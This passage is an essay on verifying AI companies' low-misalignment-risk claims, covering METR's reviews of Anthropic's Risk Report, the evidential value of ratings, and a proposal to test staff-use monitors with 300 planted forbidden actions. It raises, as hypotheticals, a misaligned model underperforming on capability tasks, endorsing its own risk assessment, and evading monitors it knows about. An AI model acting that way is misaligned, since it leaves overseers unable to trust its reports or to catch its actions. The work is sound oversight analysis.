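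In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but did neither. METR made minor changes in response to the company's comments and kept its conclusions.

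Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

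The doubt about detection is the most damaging to the claim, because a rating is useful evidence only if it would probably have been different had the risk been higher. Suppose a reviewer thinks, before reading such a report, that there is a 70% chance that the risk is low. If the company's methods would give a rating of "low" 95% of the time when the risk is low and 80% of the time when it is high, the rating raises the reviewer's estimate only to 73%. If the 80% were 20%, the estimate would rise to 92%.

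METR's reason for agreeing suggests one way the claim could fail. If the risk is low because models have limited capability, METR's agreement should lapse once they become capable enough, even if the safeguards stay the same. Anthropic could state in advance which tasks a model would have to complete to invalidate this part of the argument. Reviewers would still have to judge whether a model that failed those tasks had really tried.

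The Anthropic report also contains a section in which Claude, the company's own model, reviews the risk assessment. Claude's approval would be circular evidence, because a misaligned Claude might approve the assessment too. Criticism would be more useful. For example, if Claude pointed out a mistake in a calculation, a person could check the calculation without trusting Claude.

In another part of the same report, a threshold gave Anthropic and its reviewer, METR, something more definite to disagree about than whether a risk was "low". Anthropic's policy sets an early warning threshold for AI systems that speed up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

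Outsiders still couldn't check who was right. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. Readers therefore have to trust METR for many of the reasons behind its conclusion. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

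Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are "far too high-level and imprecise" to verify or disprove. Cotra, who works on METR's investigations, thinks it is too early to concentrate on verifying structured safety claims, because there are no settled methods for measuring this risk. She thinks companies and outside investigators should first publish much more of their evidence, so that other scientists can form their own views and assess the evaluators, whose verdicts could otherwise be no easier to check than the companies' claims.

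Her argument is a good reason not to turn "the risk is low" into 20 items and treat a pass on all of them as proof of safety. The list would look rigorous but omit whatever researchers don't yet understand. Parts of the case for low risk can already be tested, though. Anthropic claims, for example, that it is likely to prevent or limit the harm from some kinds of misalignment, partly by monitoring how its staff use the models. An outside team could plant 300 forbidden actions in the records the monitors examine, and the company could agree in advance that the claim fails if the monitors miss more than three. Experts would still have to judge whether the planted actions resemble what a misaligned model would do, particularly if it knew about the monitors.
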